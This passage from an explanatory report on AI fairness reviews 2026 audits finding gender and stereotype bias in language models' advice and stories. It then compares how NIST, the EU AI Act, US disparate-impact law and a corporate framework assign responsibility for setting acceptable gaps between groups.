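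The results in medicine are also mostly reassuring. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment for patients of different race and sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using 50 cases from that research and six new ones. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and the differences in estimated pain were all equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patients received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

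In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models to advise people about to negotiate a job offer. The 80,000 requests indicated sex only through names and pronouns. Every model suggested higher salaries to men than to women with the same qualifications, by $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and help with relocation higher for men. These differences closely matched what 500 American adults associated with caregivers and breadwinners, although the requests did not mention children or family.

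Gao and colleagues' hiring audit also tested three of the four models. It found no significant gap between women and men for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. An auditor who had tested only hiring could have concluded that none of the three disadvantaged women, yet all three advised women to ask for less money than men. This is the most direct evidence for Anthis and colleagues' claim that fairness in one use doesn't establish fairness in another.

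Stereotypes also remain in the stories that models write. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) generated about 650,000 short stories with 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added. They then asked 247 people in the UK to judge how harmful the most common associations were. Every model produced between 20 and 45 that these people considered harmful, such as Jewish characters working in finance. More capable models did no better. Yet some of these models score almost perfectly on an older multiple-choice test of bias, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7%.

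The language of the prompt changed the stereotypes. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, for example, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), by contrast, found only small differences when it translated multiple-choice questions from English into Hindi and Chinese. This may be because a translated question offers the same stereotype in every language, while a story lets the model supply its own. An audit made of translated American questions could therefore miss local stereotypes, much as an imported audit in India could miss caste.

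Le Jeune and colleagues also had the models judge the associations. The models rated stereotypes about income, education, religion and immigration as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. This is a practical objection to using AI systems to run fairness tests, because the models underrated harm in some of the subjects where they produced the most harmful stereotypes.

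These audits suggest that bias has shrunk in simple decisions and is now easier to find in open-ended answers. They don't show that bias in advice or stories has grown, because neither the study of advice nor the study of stories compared several generations of models.

### Working out the setting from very little

A court or a bank knows what decision it is making before it chooses a fairness measure, but a chatbot often has to infer this from a sentence or two, and may have no information about the user except a name. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would put flexible hours before salary. A model that relied on these averages would assume the wrong priority for 40% of each group. It could do much better by asking each user which matters more.

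*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signals of a user's group. According to Young and Matthews's summary, signals for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and both the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. A model that gives fair advice to a user who says she is a Black woman may not do so when it has only her name or way of writing.

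Sometimes a model can avoid guessing by offering more than one answer. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator has to choose one when putting a sentence about a doctor into English. Wang and colleagues point out that Google Translate can show both versions and let the user decide. This works for one sentence but would become tiresome in a long story. It is also less useful when the setting is already clear. For example, a user who asks for a picture of German soldiers in 1943 doesn't need to choose between a historical version and a diverse one.

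An organisation that uses a model for one task can supply much of the missing information. An employer can tell the model what the job requires, leave out applicants' names, and check the results for its own applicants. A user who types one line into a chatbot has no such safeguards and rarely sees what the model would have told someone else.

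## Who decides how much unfairness is acceptable

When Amsterdam tested its welfare model, city officials decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of every group. Another city could reasonably have chosen a different measure. Whoever runs such a system also has to decide how large a gap between groups to accept and what to do if the gap exceeds that limit. The table shows who makes these choices under a voluntary standard, two laws and a recent proposal for managers.

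| | Who chooses the measure | Who sets the acceptable gap | Who can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation | The organisation | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The developer | The developer, subject to later checks | Regulators |
| US law on disparate impact in employment | Federal guidelines and courts | Courts | Courts, if someone sues |
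| FAIR, a 2026 framework for managers | Staff of the firm | Staff of the firm | The firm |

### A standard that leaves the limit to each organisation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency whose technical standards many firms follow voluntarily. Its Special Publication 1270 (2022), on identifying and managing bias in AI, assumes that nobody can reduce the risk of bias to zero. It distinguishes between systemic bias from how institutions work, statistical bias in data and models, and human bias in how people interpret results. A firm that tested only its dataset would miss much of what NIST wants it to manage.

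The same idea appears in NIST's main guidance on AI, *AI RMF 1.0* (January 2023), which lists "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy systems. It doesn't specify how much bias may remain or rank fairness above or below accuracy, privacy or the other characteristics. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* explains that organisations must weigh these against each other in their own setting. Two banks could each find that they approve 80% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 72% in another. One could rebuild its model and the other could accept the gap, and both could say they had followed the framework.

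The law still limits how much unfairness an organisation can accept. NIST expects organisations to understand, manage and document their legal duties, so a bank can't use the framework to excuse a gap that a court would find unlawful.

The wording about managed bias was still on NIST's website in August 2026, but it may not last, because NIST has announced a revision on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, the White House wants the new version to drop references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST could remove those references and keep the passage on harmful bias, since an inaccurate medical test is a problem whatever one thinks of diversity programmes.

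### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets welfare. Article 10 requires the organisation that develops a high-risk system to examine its data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The organisation must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

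The EU AI Act does not name a fairness measure or a maximum gap. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", and the provider initially makes that judgment. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also checks whether its own system complies with the Act. Regulators can later demand the provider's documents and order corrections, which is the main difference from NIST's approach.

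These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the later deadlines for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime, and judges still have the discretion that Wachter and colleagues described.

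The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias. European data protection law normally restricts the use of "special category" data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not in this category, so it has always been easier to test a system for a gap between women and men than for one between ethnic groups.

An auditor who has no data on people's ethnicity may have to guess it from their surnames. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of one group and 20% of another, the groups are the same size, and the guess is right for 80% of people in each. Of the people the auditor assigns to the first group, 80% belong to it and 20% belong to the second, so their rejection rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%. The rate for those assigned to the second group is 22%. The gap therefore appears to be 6 percentage points instead of 10, and if the auditor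 had agreed to tolerate gaps of up to 7 points, the lender would pass.

The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends this permission to providers and users of all AI systems and models, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. A city that buys a welfare model can therefore test it for ethnic bias without relying on the seller. The European Commission had wanted to allow this use of data whenever it was necessary, but the Parliament and the member states restored the stricter condition of "strictly necessary". According to DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems must meet several safeguards at once, such as using the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.

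The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim but warned against weakening people's rights, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Their concern is reasonable, because a list of applicants' religions could be used to discriminate as well as to detect discrimination. But if an organisation never collects such data, no one, including the organisation, can show that its system treats religious groups fairly.

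### The US test and the four-fifths ratio

Under US employment law, a job requirement can be unlawful because of its results, even if the employer had no wish to discriminate. The Supreme Court held this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), ruling against a company that required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither was closely related to doing the job well. In 1991, Congress wrote this principle, called disparate impact, into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

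The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

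US federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule since 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below 0.8. The employer would need to hire at least 48 women to reach four-fifths.

Agencies use the ratio only to decide which cases deserve a closer look. An employer that hired 90% of the men and 75% of the women would have the same 15-point gap but would pass, because its ratio is 0.83. One that hired three of ten men and two of ten women would fail, though hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. The guidelines therefore allow agencies to pursue smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and to disregard larger ones that rest on a few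 people.

The three steps also offer a practical way to handle the conflict between fairness measures. An employer must explain unequal selection rates, but the rates alone are not enough to find it at fault. If the test predicts performance well, the employer may keep it unless another test would work as well and produce a smaller gap in selection rates.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

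The third step matters more for software than it did for paper tests. A developer can train hundreds of models on the same records, and many will be about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Choosing among them may narrow a gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) identifies four limits on how far such a search can go.

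A model that looks less discriminatory on past data may not be less discriminatory for new applicants. Suppose a developer has 20 models, and each truly selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, a gap of 10 points. If the developer tests each model on a fresh sample of 500 people per group, chance will move the measured gap by about 3 points either way, and the smallest of the 20 gaps will typically be between 4 and 5 points. The developer might choose that model and announce that the gap has halved when nothing has changed. Testing the chosen model again on new people would reveal the error.

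The second limit is mathematical. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model classifies 90% of people correctly overall. Because the groups are equal in size, their error rates add up to 20 points. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate. The base rates differ by 30 points, so the selection rates must differ by at least 30 − 20 = 10 points in any model with the same accuracy.

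Also, no known method can search for alternatives quickly in every case. Finally, an alternative that meets the firm's needs may leave its customers worse off, as when a lender narrows its gap in approvals by making loans that people can't repay.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas also show that simple, cheap strategies are often very effective at finding models with smaller gaps, so the earlier results don't give a firm a good excuse not to search. It doesn't have to find the best possible model to improve on the one it has.

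A more serious obstacle is that the law puts the burden of identifying the alternative on the rejected applicant, even though only the employer has the model, the records and the engineers. The applicant can usually identify it only if a court first orders the employer to hand over its data.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has been attacking much of this system, which it runs, since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as they could. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion declaring the federal guidelines unconstitutional. It addressed the opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

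The opinion mainly argues that employers make decisions by race because they fear being sued. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The city lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. The opinion says that in future an employer should have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that disparate impact should count only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

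New Haven is a real example of the problem, but the remedy goes far beyond it. Almost any model that predicts performance slightly better than chance is rational and helpful. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows thinks the right question about any screening tool, on paper or in software, is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can answer that question without favouring anyone by race.

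The opinion treats even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. Suppose a firm has ten equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest gap between racial groups. It judges every applicant by the same rule, but it looked at results by race to choose that rule. On a strict reading, someone could accuse the firm of discriminating by choosing this model, but if the firm refused to choose it, a worker could cite the refusal as evidence against the firm.

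Courts don't have to accept any of this. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. The change is in who is likely to bring them. Several agencies have withdrawn in 2026:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination with effect from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.
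- The Transportation Department rescinded its version in June, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports, and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
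- The health department issued a similar rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines. The tool that ranked patients by cost is the kind of case the old approach could reach, because nobody had to intend its bias.

On 3 December the Education Department also scrapped its guidance on AI bias in schools, along with more than 100 other documents (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

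The EEOC may soon withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths ratio. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency planned to issue a final rule rescinding them, effective January 2027. The plan had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC apparently hadn't published the rule by early December. Employers would also lose the accepted way to prove that a test is related to the job, which is to follow the guidelines.

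Other plans would make gaps harder to see. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency considers the reports unnecessary and costly. They cover people who already have jobs, so they could never show whether a hiring tool rejected one group more often. A less noticed proposal, which matters more for AI, would end the duty to keep records that allow an analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EU, by contrast, has been letting more organisations use such data.

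Title VII still allows workers to sue, and some states and cities have been adding their own requirements. National Law Review mentions bias audits for automated hiring tools and state standards for disparate impact. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. In lending, disparate-impact claims were still possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws as of April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. A company that operates nationally may therefore have to meet the strictest state's standard.

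### Managing fairness like cybersecurity

Firms make most of these decisions long before a court sees them. Jing Tian, who studies information systems at Penn State, and colleagues have proposed a way to organise this work called FAIR, short for Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness. Tian describes it in an interview in *Q&A* (Livingston, 2026). Its premise is that firms have to keep working on fairness, just as they have to keep working on computer security.

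Tian gives the example of an emergency department that uses AI to decide which patients to see first. A doctor may want the same criteria for everyone, a patients' advocate may want priority for underserved communities, and an administrator may want to treat as many people as possible. All three aims are legitimate, and they will keep conflicting as patients, rules and expectations change.

FAIR separates each system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions, so that staff can locate problems. AI agents watch for new gaps in each part, and human experts decide which need attention. The agents then propose and test changes, which people must approve. A central team sets minimum requirements for monitoring, documentation and human approval across the firm, and the team responsible for each system adapts them. A tool that recommends products could make routine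 adjustments almost by itself, while one that helps decide who gets medical treatment would need much closer oversight.

Continuous checking could catch corrections that stop working when the population changes, but it also produces false alarms. If a firm makes 20 comparisons a month and treats any result with a 5% chance of arising by luck as a warning, it will have about 12 false warnings a year even if there are no real gaps between groups. Staff who adjusted the model each time could create the gaps they were trying to remove. It would be better to wait until a gap reappears in new data. For loans, the error rates may also not be known for years, because it takes that long to learn who repaid.

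The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker on motive. A firm usually suffers when someone steals its data, so it has its own reasons to prevent theft, but it may lose nothing, or even make money, when its model wrongly turns away reliable customers from one group. Tian and colleagues want firms to seek feedback from users and employees, but under their framework the firm still makes the final decision.

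### The people who live with the mistakes

Asking the public how much error is acceptable in an AI system can give a misleading answer, because most people may never be subject to its decisions. In a study of AI in welfare decisions, summarised by the Max Planck Society, researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the US and UK to choose between waiting for a human administrator, for example for eight weeks, and getting a faster decision from an AI system with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection.

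Many people would accept slightly more mistakes in return for a shorter wait, but people who received benefits were significantly more reluctant. Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients understood non-recipients' views better than non-recipients understood theirs.

About 20% of the US sample received benefits, roughly as in the population. Suppose 60% of non-recipients would accept the AI system but only 30% of recipients would. Overall support would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, so a government could claim majority approval for a system that most recipients reject. Participants made hypothetical choices about speed and error rather than gaps between groups. Still, the results are a good reason for officials to ask recipients directly instead of imagining what they would say.

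### Whether "managed" bias is an excuse

If no system can be free of bias, a firm can describe any bias as managed. For example, a lender's model might wrongly reject 12% of reliable applicants in one group and 20% in another. The lender records the gap, puts a manager in charge of it and reviews it every three months. Five years later, the lender has minutes from every review, but the gap is the same size. Whether this process is an excuse depends on what else the law requires the lender to do.

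A duty to document achieves little if nobody outside the firm reads the documents. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary, including the ratio of selection rates. The law sets no minimum ratio, and employers decide whether their own software falls under it. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the rest may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell which. National Law Review advises employers to analyse their workforce data through lawyers so that the results stay confidential. This is sensible legal advice, but it may keep the best evidence of a gap from applicants.

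A duty to justify the gap is more demanding, provided that someone else judges the justification. The lender could easily show that its model is "helpful", which is all the Justice Department would require of an employer. It would be much harder to show that no equally profitable model has a smaller gap, because the lender would have to look for one. That search is therefore the best safeguard against the excuse, despite its limits.

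Monitoring is useful only if some result obliges the firm to act. The lender in the example measured its gap twenty times. If it had promised in advance to change or withdraw the model if the gap stayed above 5 points for two reviews in a row, it would have had to act within six months.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they give the most help to the people who are best able to use them. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 people in the first group appeal but only 10 in the second. If every appeal succeeds, 60 wrongful rejections remain in the first group and 90 in the second, so error rates that were equal before the appeals are now unequal. Some people never learn that there was a decision they could appeal. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16* describes how job adverts on social media can steer women towards care work and men towards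 better-paid technical jobs, and people can't complain about an advert they were never shown. The UK's equality regulator has raised this with LinkedIn directly, an approach that doesn't depend on someone complaining.

The AI Act will give people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. An explanation makes an appeal easier to write but doesn't by itself change the decision.

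Banning every gap would not work either. No imperfect system could comply, and if measuring a gap put a firm in breach of the law, the firm would have a strong reason not to measure. So requiring gaps to be "managed" is defensible, but only when someone other than the firm can set and enforce the limit. In Amsterdam, for example, the council that represented benefit recipients could ask officials to stop the welfare model but could not force them to.
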